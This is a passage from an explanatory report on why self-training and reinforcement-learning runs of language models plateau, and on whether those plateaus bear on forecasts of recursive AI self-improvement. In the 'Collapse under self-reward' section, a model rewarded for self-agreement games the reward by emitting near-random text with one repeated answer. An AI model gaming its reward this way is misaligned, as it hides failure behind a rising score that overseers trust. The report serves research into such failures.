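When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on grade-school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It shrank at about the same rate in all four Qwen-1.5 models they used, which had 7 to 72 billion parameters. In the smallest model, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. This is consistent with the example above if the model comes to repeat mistakes it can't recognize and loses right answers it used to find occasionally.

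Part of the early improvement came from learning to put answers in the required format, which has nothing to do with judgment. This is why accuracy in two of the models rose by more than the gap after the first round.

The checking method also affected when the loop stalled. When the seven-billion-parameter model only labeled each answer correct or incorrect, without reasoning first, the gap vanished after a single round. Combining checks can widen the gap. For Qwen-2 72B, it was at most 2.5 points with any one of three checks and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. Song and colleagues measured this before any training, so it doesn't show whether combined checks would keep a loop improving for longer. Still, these results mean that a stall after three rounds is a limit of the model with one particular check, and a better check by the same model might raise that limit.

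Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned the idea into equations. Let S be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers and V its uncertainty about the answers it selects as best, with lower values counting as better. Both fall at rates that depend on the gap between them:

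dS/dt = −α × E and dV/dt = −β × E, where E = k × (S − V) − b

Here α, β, k and b are constants, and α is larger than β, so the ordinary answers catch up with the selected ones. The gap then shrinks exponentially to a final value, and the total improvement in S is

α / (α − β) × (initial gap − final gap)

If selection doesn't improve (β = 0), the model gains only as much as its initial gap. If selection improves half as fast as the ordinary answers, the model gains twice that. A loop can therefore gain more than its initial gap, but only a fixed multiple of it.

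The equations fitted ten rounds of training on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with an R² above 0.9. This fit is weak evidence for the mechanism, because an exponential with adjustable constants fits most curves that level off smoothly. Uncertainty is also a poor proxy for ability, since a confidently wrong model scores well on it.

A better test is to add outside information and see whether the loop stalls at a higher level. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the selected answers with ones from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, and measured accuracy on the training problems. On the harder of two mathematics datasets, Phi-4-mini reached 46.2% instead of 45.1%, and Llama-3.2-3B reached 52.5% instead of 49.2%. On the easier dataset, neither model clearly gained. DeepSeek-V3 scored only 91% there, and both models had already reached about 89% without it, so its answers could add little.

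### The same model with and without an answer key

The clearest evidence comes from *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), which used logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The solver must work out who is who from the islanders' statements. Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, wrote several solutions to each puzzle and then judged each one several times. Training taught the model to prefer solutions it had consistently judged correct over those it had consistently judged wrong. Other runs used an answer key to judge the solutions instead.

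| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round, own judgment | 40.7% |
| Two rounds, own judgment | 43.3% |
| Three rounds, own judgment | 44.1% |
| Two rounds, own judgment, easy puzzles before harder ones | 44.8% |
| One round, answer key | 46.6% |
| Two rounds of own judgment, then one with the answer key | 52.6% |
| Two rounds, answer key, easy puzzles before harder ones | 53.3% |

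The third round probably added even less than the table suggests. In each later round, Qi and colleagues tried four thresholds for how consistent the judgments had to be, and the table gives the best result. Averaged over the four thresholds, accuracy was 42.2% after two rounds and 42.4% after three.

After two rounds of training on its own judgment, Gemma 3 4B gained about nine points on the same kind of puzzle from one round with the answer key. The plateau was therefore an artifact if read as evidence that the model can't get better at these puzzles. But the narrower claim, that the model can't get much further on its own judgment, still held with more rounds, different thresholds and a better ordering of the puzzles.

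Model size made a large difference. Qi and colleagues also had the model revise rejected solutions and trained it on the pairs in which the revision was accepted. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, almost as high as the 53.6% it reached with the answer key, but the one-billion-parameter version didn't improve. This suggests that larger models may depend less on outside judgments. However, the 53.6% came from only one round with the answer key, and the smaller Gemma gained almost seven more points from a second round, so 53.6% may be well below what the larger model could reach with an answer key.

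Gains were also smaller on problems without a definite answer. After training on its judgments of 20,000 varied reasoning problems, including proofs, Gemma 3 4B improved by 1.6 points on a standard mathematics test and not at all on grade-school problems. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model can't reliably tell a plausible but flawed argument from a sound one. They couldn't separate this from the effect of using different problems, because the new ones had no answer key.

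#### Training without any check

If a loop keeps all its output, a and b are both 1 and the formula predicts no gain. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* using OLMo-2, a family of open models whose original training text is public. In each of three rounds, a model generated a billion tokens and then trained on them.

The seven-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on how much real text it was given as a prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model's average fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Keeping only the text that was most or least predictable to the smaller model didn't raise its score either. A round of training on a billion tokens of human-selected text raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger one's unchanged, so the training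 settings alone don't explain the decline.

These results show a slow decline rather than a plateau, and they cover only two model sizes. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-improvement works, the gains probably come from information that people build into the loop, such as well-chosen prompts and filters. Their experiment is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't test it, because they never added a check for correctness.

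### Loops with a perfect checker

Poor judgment can't explain a stall when a program checks every answer exactly. Strozzi built a self-training loop with this kind of check, using Qwen3-4B and no larger model. Qwen3-4B saw two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting a date, and wrote a short program to reproduce it. An interpreter ran the program on those examples and on others the model hadn't seen. In each round, the model trained only on its own programs that had passed.

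On easy tasks, success with eight attempts per task rose by an average of 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On hard tasks, the average gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points. The table compares one run with its starting model, which had already been trained on tasks of this type.

| Model | Easy tasks, 8 attempts | Easy tasks, 64 attempts | Hard tasks, 8 attempts | Hard tasks, 64 attempts |
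|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

With 64 attempts, the ranking reversed, and the starting model solved more tasks than the trained one in all four training runs, by 6 to 15 out of 200. Strozzi concludes that self-training "amplifies but does not compound", meaning that it makes rare solutions more common but doesn't extend what the model can find.

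Two rounds are too few to establish a plateau, and the gains on hard tasks were still clear in the second round. Strozzi also trained each new model only on the latest programs, to make any collapse easy to see, and this may have caused some of the narrowing. Progress slowed long before the trained model could reliably solve the tasks that the starting model could solve with repeated attempts. The starting model could solve 68% of the easy tasks within 64 attempts, but after two rounds the trained model's most likely answer was right for only 38%. Better training might therefore bring further gains even if the loop never produces solutions beyond the starting model's reach.

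Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, found similar narrowing when they used known answers to select the training solutions. They trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters for five rounds on mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions. Single-attempt accuracy tended to level off or dip after four or five rounds, while answers became less varied and performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem declined. Five rounds provide only weak evidence of a plateau that starts at round four or five. The models also saw the same problems in every round, so they may have had nothing left to learn from them.

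### Collapse under self-reward

When a training loop rewards a model for agreeing with itself, the model's performance can fall rather than level off. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and those that gave the most common answer earned a reward of 1. They trained a second model on the same problems with the true answers.

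At first the self-rewarded model and the model trained on true answers improved at about the same rate, and on two of three training sets the self-rewarded model matched the other model's best results on separate competition problems. On the third set, about 17,000 harder problems, the self-rewarded model peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving slowly. The self-rewarded model also collapsed on one of the other sets when training continued longer.

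The model's reward jumped just as its accuracy fell. It had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. This is the best possible strategy when the reward is for agreement, because identical answers always agree. Early in training, the easiest way for the model to agree with itself more often was to become more accurate, but eventually it became easier to repeat one answer. Xu and colleagues' majority-vote runs, which ended in endless repetition, suggest that this danger is not specific to one model.

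Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training at the peak, which a developer can find by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers. But those answers are outside information, and without them the developer would see only a rising reward.

The comparison with true answers rules out the model's size and the training problems as the cause of the collapse. The collapse is still a real limit of this reward, because longer training makes it worse and a better optimizer may only reach the standard answer sooner.

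### Does RLVR add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

In RLVR, a program checks the answers, so the model can't earn rewards just by agreeing with itself. Researchers disagree about whether it has a different limit. Some think RLVR only makes a model more reliable at finding solutions that it could already find occasionally. If so, its accuracy with one attempt could never exceed the share of problems that the base model (the model before this training) can solve in a very large number of attempts, and a plateau near that level would be real.

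Yue and colleagues gave the best-known evidence for this view in 2025. As Strozzi summarizes their results, trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem but lost when each had many, across several model families, training algorithms and types of problem. The range of problems a model could solve narrowed as training went on. Distillation from a stronger model, however, introduced new ways of reasoning, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that a teacher's solutions helped far more than self-training on rarely solved problems.

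#### Two replies

The ProRL team replied that RLVR needs more time and more varied problems, and reported success on problems that the base model had never solved. Strozzi objects that a problem with no successes may only need more attempts. In Strozzi's own experiment, some types of task seemed impossible with three to five examples of each, but the model solved 5% to 38% of them in a larger sample.

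The second reply, from Wen and colleagues, is that pass@k gives base models too much credit because it ignores the reasoning. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would hit the right one with probability

1 − 0.999^1024 = 64%

Given many attempts, a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, even though it doesn't guess at random. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if another model also judged its reasoning to be sound. By this measure, RLVR kept its lead on AIME problems even with many attempts. The result depends on how well the judging model spots flawed reasoning.

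#### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns. The team trained one Qwen and one Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps and gave them up to 1,024 attempts per test problem. Usually, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the Qwen model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on one set of programming problems.

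They also compared the strategies that the Qwen model used before and after training, with 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance (0.95^16) of not appearing in 16 attempts.

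A higher pass@1024 doesn't prove that a model has gained a new ability either. Suppose that in any single attempt, a base model has a one in 10,000 chance of using a strategy that solves a problem. The chance that the strategy appears in 1,024 attempts is about 10%. If training raises its probability to one in 100 per attempt, that chance rises to almost 100%, although the base model already had the strategy. Cheng and colleagues prove in a simplified model that RL can widen or narrow the range of solved problems by changing the probabilities of existing strategies, without adding any.

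Much of the dispute therefore depends on how rare a solution has to be before it counts as absent. A language model assigns some probability to almost any text, so "the base model could never write this" is almost never strictly true. But a developer limited to 100 attempts benefits when a solution's frequency rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, whether or not that counts as a new ability.

Short RLVR runs on mathematics often narrow what a model can solve, which could make later gains harder. This doesn't show that the base model's pass@1024 is a ceiling, because pass@1024 rose on some tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained for only 200 steps, too few to test the ProRL team's claim about runs of thousands of steps.

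### A chess plateau that is still unexplained

Some plateaus could be real limits or artifacts, and nobody can tell which because nobody has done the experiments. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes an AlphaZero-style program trained from scratch for two and a half days on eight consumer graphics processors. When Braun continued the training, progress nearly stopped. Over 9.2 hours, the program's average rating was 2,373.7 Elo in the first 14 tests and 2,376.7 in the last 14.

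The measurement leaves some room for improvement. The 100-game matches that Braun used to rate the finished program had margins of about 50 Elo either way. If each of the 28 tests was about as uncertain, the difference between the two averages has a margin of about 19 Elo, so the program could have gained 20 Elo in that time. Braun expects that further training might add tens of Elo but not hundreds, and proposes four changes to test:

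- A larger network. Braun briefly continued training with one that started out playing exactly like the smaller network. It matched the smaller network's strength but didn't clearly exceed it.
- More search in the training games. The program was using 600 simulations per move at the selected checkpoint, and the planned increase to 800 came later.
- Less reuse of positions. Training used each new position about four times. In 90-minute comparisons, using positions 6.25 or 8 times led to similar strength, but Braun doesn't report a test below four. Leela's developers had aimed for one use or slightly less.
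- A larger store of past games. It held 16 million positions at the selected checkpoint, and the limit was 20 million.

Each of these possible causes has a parallel in an earlier self-play project, which makes it plausible but doesn't show that it is the cause here. The short trial of a larger network doesn't rule out network size, because a network that starts as a copy of a smaller one may need a long time to use its extra capacity.

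Five training runs continued from the same checkpoint, one with each change and one with none, would decide the matter if they all used the same amount of computation. Training a larger network from scratch on the stored games would also show whether a network could learn more from them, as in Leela's case. Renting the computers for the original run cost $43.20, so cost alone doesn't explain why plateaus like this one stay unresolved. The work would also take several more days, and someone has to think the answer is worth that time.

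### Why nobody knows how common artifacts are

Knowing what share of self-training plateaus are artifacts would help a developer with a stalled run judge how likely more work is to succeed. This share can't be estimated from the published cases, because people only discover that a plateau is an artifact if they keep working on it, and they seldom publish failed attempts to get past one.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 100 training runs stall and 30 of the plateaus are artifacts. Teams keep working on 20 of the runs, including six of the artifacts. They get five of these 20 runs improving again and fail with the other 15. They publish all five successes but only three of the failures.

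| Way of counting | Share of artifacts |
|---|---|
| All stalled runs, with full knowledge | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Published attempts to get past a plateau | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Successes among all stalled runs | 5 of 100 (5%) |

Estimates of how many plateaus are artifacts could range from almost none, if every plateau is treated as real until proven otherwise, to most, if the estimate relies only on publications.

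The example still assumes that teams choose at random which runs to keep working on. In practice, they are more likely to continue when something looks wrong, as when Leela stopped capturing undefended queens, or when many people care about the result. Runs that level off smoothly get less attention, so artifacts among them are more likely to go unnoticed. The count would also depend on which claim researchers test, as with Gemma's plateau on the logic puzzles, so they would first have to agree on one.

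A usable estimate would require researchers to take a random sample of stalled runs, spend a fixed amount of effort on each and report every outcome. They would also need to decide beforehand which changes to try and how large a gain would count. Even then, the estimate would apply only to the kinds of run they sampled, and more effort on each run would probably turn up more artifacts.

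## How well a training curve reveals a ceiling

A developer can't look up how often such plateaus turn out to be artifacts, but can estimate a stalled run's ceiling by fitting a curve to it. If the run is too short to determine the ceiling, the estimate is little better than a guess. Even if the estimate is accurate, it applies to the recipe in use, and the developer may mistake it for a limit of the model.

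### What early data can't determine

The saturating curve that Khatri and colleagues use is

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

When C is far below Cmid, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula reduces to

R(C) ≈ R0 + (A − R0) × (C / Cmid)^B

A and Cmid now appear only in the combination (A − R0) / Cmid^B. If B is 1, doubling both A − R0 and Cmid leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged. The table shows this for two invented runs with R0 = 0.2 and B = 1.

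| Compute (C) | A = 0.6, Cmid = 10 | A = 1.0, Cmid = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.238 |
| 2 | 0.267 | 0.273 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.360 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.467 |
| 20 | 0.467 | 0.600 |
| 40 | 0.520 | 0.733 |

The runs are 0.6 points apart at C = 2 and 21 points apart by C = 40. Khatri and colleagues evaluate a model with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems. At the C = 2 pass rate, random variation in the attempts alone gives a standard error of up to 0.35 points, so one evaluation of each run couldn't reliably tell them apart.

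Biochemists have the same problem when they fit the Michaelis-Menten equation, which relates the speed of an enzyme reaction to the concentration of the substance the enzyme acts on. The training curve has the same form when B = 1. *Beyond the Michaelis-Menten equation* shows that at concentrations far below the half-saturation point, the data determine only the ratio of the equation's two parameters. *Diverse Data Sets Can Yield Reliable Information through Mechanistic Modeling* concludes that measurements must cover a wide range that includes the half-saturation point. A biochemist can extend the range by raising the concentration, but a developer has to pay for a longer run.

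Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran into this difficulty with small language models that they trained first on human chess games and then, by RLVR, on chess puzzles. They found A "weakly identified" and had enough data to fit ceilings only for their models with 20 million parameters. For the rest, they measured the slope of the curve, which the saturating formula gives as

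gain per tenfold increase in C ≈ 2.3 × B × (R − R0) × (A − R) / (A − R0)

The slope is small both near the start and near the ceiling. In the first invented run above, it is about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute when the run has made 10% of its eventual gain and has 36 points left to gain. It is the same at 90%, when only 4 points are left. The curve is steepening at 10% and flattening at 90% when plotted against the logarithm of compute, but seeing the difference takes a long stretch of clean data.

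### How far ahead ScaleRL's curves predicted

Khatri and colleagues tested their curves by fitting them to the early part of a run and then continuing the run. The last two columns of the table follow from their fitted parameters.

| Run | GPU-hours used for the fit | GPU-hours at the end | Share of eventual gain when the fit ended | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, 768 answers per update | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |
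| 8B model, 2,048 answers per update | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |

The predictions closely matched the later results. For the longest run, the estimated ceiling stayed between 0.645 and 0.655 whichever part of the curve Khatri and colleagues used.

These predictions came late, however, because each fit ended when the run had already reached three to five times its Cmid and had little left to gain. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, credit the method with "reliable extrapolation from early, cheap runs". The tests support that claim for runs well past their midpoint, but they don't show that anyone can forecast a ceiling from the first tenth of the climb.

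The estimate also depends on the formula. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the same run:

R(C) = A − D / C^B

A power law fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 1.0. Leaving out everything before 5,000 hours lowered that to 0.74. The saturating curve gave 0.645 both times, and the run did level off near 0.65. The two formulas are nearly identical far above Cmid, so the power law gave the right ceiling when the researchers fitted it only to late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours. Someone with only the first half of the run would have had to choose the right formula in advance.

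The saturating curve never falls, whatever its parameters, so it can't predict a collapse. A recipe modeled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many answers ran into the length limit. Khatri and colleagues found that, at the usual batch size, training typically broke down once 10% to 15% of answers hit that limit, which makes this share a better warning sign than anything in the fitted curve.

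### Saturating and log-linear laws

Some researchers use a log-linear law instead, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. It has no ceiling and would eventually predict scores above 100%, so it can only hold for part of a run.

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues compared the log-linear and saturating laws on their Qwen model. They trained it once on mathematics alone and once with coding problems added, fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, and continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both laws fitted those steps about equally well. After step 200, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the run with coding problems flattened as the saturating law predicted. Extrapolation to about twice the compute worked well for mathematics and for the average over five benchmarks, but was less reliable for coding and planning.

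A good fit therefore says little about which law will hold later. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of RL, that both laws approximate the same learning process over a short enough stretch. The ceilings in their saturating fits show how much this matters:

| Training data and benchmark | Score at step 200 | Ceiling, compute in GPU-hours | Ceiling, compute in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
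| Mathematics and coding, AIME 2024 | 46.2% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics and coding, LiveCodeBench (coding) | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |
| Mathematics, LiveCodeBench | 35.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics, MATH500 | 87.4% | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, the same run has either 12 points left to gain or about one, depending on whether the researchers measure training in GPU-hours or steps. The ceilings of 100% are at the upper limit the fit allowed. For the mathematics run on LiveCodeBench, the fit in steps put Cmid at about 20,000 steps, a hundred times as many as the data covers. Cheng and colleagues caution that such values don't establish long-run ceilings.

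How well a training curve predicts later performance also depends on the measure used. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained programs to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, with ten runs per configuration. They compared the average game score with an Elo rating based on which of two programs scored higher on the same levels. A log-linear law in Elo predicted the results of ten times more compute to within about 6 percentage points of win rate. The same kind of law for the average score extrapolated much worse, and in Craftax it didn't even fit the original data.

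At a hundred times more compute, the Elo law predicted ratings about 80 points too high in both games. That could be the start of flattening, but two games are limited evidence. Zheng and colleagues also enlarged the network as compute grew, so their curve shows the ratings that more compute can achieve, but not the ceiling of any one network.

Although the overall trend was smooth, a larger network in Craftax beat a smaller one at 10^14 operations, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and won again at 10^15. Over that range, the programs stopped fighting enemies and learned to find the entrance to a dungeon. A developer who compared the networks only at 3 × 10^14 operations would have picked the wrong one for a longer run.

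Two habits would make published ceilings more trustworthy. One is to test competing formulas on data not used to fit them. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) fits a power law and a saturating curve to the first 70% of the points and compares their predictions for the rest. The other is to call the estimate a ceiling only if the curve has flattened. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) requires a nearly flat final fifth and would otherwise report only a lower bound. This rule can fail because a run with a low B can look flat while still several points below its ceiling.

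### Accurate predictions of removable plateaus

Even a perfect estimate of the ceiling, A, applies only to the recipe that produced the curve. Longer answers raised the ceiling of Khatri and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter model from 0.610 to 0.645, although both runs followed their predicted curves. Someone who had seen only the run with shorter answers could have predicted its plateau correctly but would have been wrong to call it the model's limit.

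In their earlier recipe, the precision fix also raised the ceiling, as did permanently dropping problems that the model had solved in at least 90% of its attempts. Pretraining also matters. In Shen and colleagues' smallest chess models, the fitted ceiling was higher when pretraining had left the model better at predicting human moves.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, treats most plateaus as saturation rather than artifacts. It calls them "not a bug to chase" and advises against changing settings to seek further gains. To tell saturation from a stall, it recommends comparing the results of repeated attempts at each problem. In a stalled run, all the attempts in a group soon get the same result, whereas in a saturated run the results still vary but the average has stopped rising.

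This check is easy to run and detects an important fault, the loss of the training signal. But varied results don't prove saturation. When ProRL-1.5B-v2 had leveled off, 41% of its answers still came from problems with mixed results, and it improved again on new problems. The guide's advice makes sense for someone with a small budget and an acceptable score, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the model can't improve further.

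### Tests for an artifact

To show that a plateau is an artifact, a developer has to change something and get a gain that has no other explanation. Each test below rules out one alternative explanation. A seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, such as the order of the problems.

| Test | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Change one factor, with the same starting model and compute | Another change caused the gain | Two faults that each hide the benefit of repairing the other |
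| Repeat both versions with several seeds | One run was lucky or unlucky | An error that all the runs share, such as a bug |
| Add a positive control, a change that should certainly help | The evaluation can't detect learning at all | The evaluation misses gains smaller than the control's |
| Measure against an outside standard | The reward or rating rose without a real gain | The standard has faults or a ceiling of its own |

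Changing one factor at a time can miss repairs that work only together. Suppose a tight limit on answer length and a faulty checker would each cap a model's score at 60%. Fixing either one alone leaves the score at 60%, so a developer who tries them in turn will wrongly rule out both. How much a repair helps can also depend on the rest of the training recipe, as it did with the precision fix.

Testing every combination of repairs soon takes too much compute. Five suspected faults give 32 combinations, and three seeds for each make 96 runs. At 16,000 GPU-hours per run, that is about 1.5 million GPU-hours, nearly four times what Khatri and colleagues used for their whole study. A developer can start with far fewer runs by applying all five repairs at once. If the score rises, the plateau was an artifact, and the developer can remove the repairs one by one to look for the cause. If it doesn't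 rise, one repair may have hurt the score enough to cancel the benefit of another.

Running more seeds lets a developer detect smaller gains. If the final scores of runs that differ only in seed have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a difference between two single runs has to exceed about 4 points to be distinguishable from chance. With five runs of each version, about 2 points are enough. Many of the gains reported for stalled language models are smaller than 4 points and come from one run of each version.

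A positive control matters most when a repair appears to do nothing because, unlike a frozen control, it shows whether the score would move if the model did learn. The developer could train a copy on a stronger model's solutions, or introduce a known fault and then remove it. If the score stays flat in the positive control too, the failed repair is not evidence that the model has reached a limit.

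The training loop shouldn't be able to influence the outside standard, which could be a perfect solver, a fixed group of opponents or problems with known answers. Such a standard would have shown the failure of the self-rewarded model whose reward jumped while its accuracy collapsed. Developers should still track scores on held-out problems from the training source, because outside scores can stop improving before those scores do.

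### When every known fix fails

A successful repair can refute the claim that a model has reached its limit. Failed repairs only make the claim more likely, and how much more depends on how many artifacts the repairs would have caught. Suppose a developer initially thinks an artifact and a real limit are equally likely. If the available tests catch 60% of artifacts and all of them come out negative, the chance of an artifact falls to

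0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 29%

Suppose a plateau has a 50% chance of being an artifact, and none of the known fixes lifts it. The chance then falls to 9% if those fixes catch 90% of artifacts, but only to 44% if they catch 20%. Nobody knows the true share, because the known fixes address only faults that someone has already found. Before MiniMax traced its stalled run to rounding in the last layer, few teams would have thought to try 32-bit arithmetic there.

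A trial can also be too short to show the benefit of a good repair. Khatri and colleagues' fitted curves imply that, if their runs with shorter and longer answers both started from a pass rate of 0.30, the run with longer answers overtook the other only after about 35,000 GPU-hours. In a trial of 16,000 GPU-hours, using longer answers would have looked like a failure.

To show convincingly that a plateau is a real limit, researchers need a reason why no permitted change could help. For pure self-distillation with a fixed penalty, a mathematical proof provides that reason. In a solved game, it is enough to show that the program already plays perfectly. For most language-model plateaus, researchers have only a flat curve and a list of changes that didn't help.

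## Forecasts of AI self-improvement that rest on observed ceilings

Flat training curves also come up in the debate about whether AI systems will soon improve themselves faster than people can keep up with. One argument is that if models that learn from their own outputs level off, AI's improvement of itself will level off too. This argument uses "self-improvement" in two senses.

### Self-training and automated AI research

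In self-training, a model learns from its own outputs under a given recipe. In automated AI research, AI systems do the work that produces their successors, such as writing training software, running experiments and changing the recipe. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to, starting from the mathematician Irving John Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could design better machines. Good's machine designs a different machine rather than training on its own outputs.

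A ceiling in self-training is weak evidence about the pace of automated research. Suppose, as an invented example, that every training run nears its ceiling within a month and then stops improving, and that every six months researchers find a change that raises the ceiling by 3 points. Every run plateaus, but the best score rises by 6 points a year. If AI systems help researchers find such changes twice as fast, the best score rises by 12 points a year, though the curves of the individual runs look the same.

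Several of Leela Chess Zero's training runs stalled, but its networks kept getting stronger because the developers kept changing the design.

A ceiling in self-training limits automated research only if the researchers, human or AI, can't change the training method. Models can get past some ceilings only with help from outside the training loop. For example, a model that can't recognize its own mistakes stops learning from its own judgment. But a researcher can add a program that checks the model's answers, or run an experiment and learn from the result. Experiments take computing time, so much of the debate about automated research is about how much computing time it requires.

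Many plateaus turned out to be artifacts, but that is not evidence that the next repairs will come faster. Somebody had to find each fault, and several of the repairs gained only a few points.

### Lambert on friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026) that models already help build their successors. For this to lead to runaway progress, models would have to keep improving themselves, each improvement would have to make the next one larger, and the process could not lose efficiency. Lambert thinks friction will prevent all three conditions from being met, and he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

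One source of friction in AI self-improvement is that agents (AI systems that work through a task on their own) are good at improving a single number, such as test-set error, while a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. As a precedent, Lambert cites AutoML, software that searches for good network designs and settings. It drew excitement between 2017 and 2022 but never changed Lambert's own job.

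Another is that extra agents help less and less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could direct 30 or 40 well, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law from computer design. If a share p of the work can be divided among n workers and the rest can't be divided, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

With p = 90%, ten agents speed up the work by a factor of 5.3, a hundred by 9.2 and a thousand by 9.9, and the speedup stays below 10 however many agents are added.

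Finally, Lambert argues that people decide who gets computing power. The improvements agents make today use less than $1 million worth of computing power a day, and Lambert doubts that companies would give AI systems billions of dollars' worth to run experiments from start to finish.

These arguments would hold even if every plateau in self-training proved to be an artifact, because they concern the time and money needed to find the next recipe. But the limit in Amdahl's law depends on how the work is organized, much as a fitted ceiling depends on the recipe. If AI took over half of the 10% that can't be divided, and that half could be split among agents, the maximum speedup would rise from 10 times to 20 times. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* includes this effect in a growth model, where the outcome depends partly on how quickly better technology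 raises the limit on parallel research. Lambert expects the intuition of the best few researchers to remain the bottleneck, a prediction about the limits of AI's abilities that better models could refute.

Lambert relies on observed ceilings at one point, arguing that many AI abilities level off at the limits of human taste, as writing quality has. The J-Zero experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because its model leveled off much sooner on open-ended tasks when the researchers froze its judge. A plateau in writing could likewise come from whoever or whatever grades it, though an experiment on one small model is weak evidence about the largest ones.

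Lambert argues mainly from experience building models. The essay's only long-run statistic comes from a passage by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who noted that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This may show that invention gets harder, but the peak came decades before AI research began.

### Naam on diminishing returns

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates from OpenAI's data that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam also compares measured progress with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, and argues that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources.

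Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the same two opposing forces. Better AI speeds up progress by doing more and better research, but progress slows as researchers use up the easy improvements.

A simple model shows what the strength of the loop means. Suppose that each unit of progress from other sources makes AI good enough to contribute s further units. Those contribute s² more, and so on. The total is

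1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1 / (1 − s)

AI speeds up progress by a fixed factor if s is below 1, but if s reaches 1, the sum has no limit and the loop sustains itself. On this reading, Naam's estimate corresponds to an s between 0.1 and 0.2, which means progress is 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it. Naam may define strength differently in his model.

Naam's case doesn't depend on a training plateau either, because fixing a plateau is just one more improvement. The question is whether such improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Artifacts could still distort the data, since a benchmark full of faulty problems makes returns seem to diminish faster than they do. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

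### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Less than six weeks after Naam's essay, the evaluation group METR published evidence that progress had sped up. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

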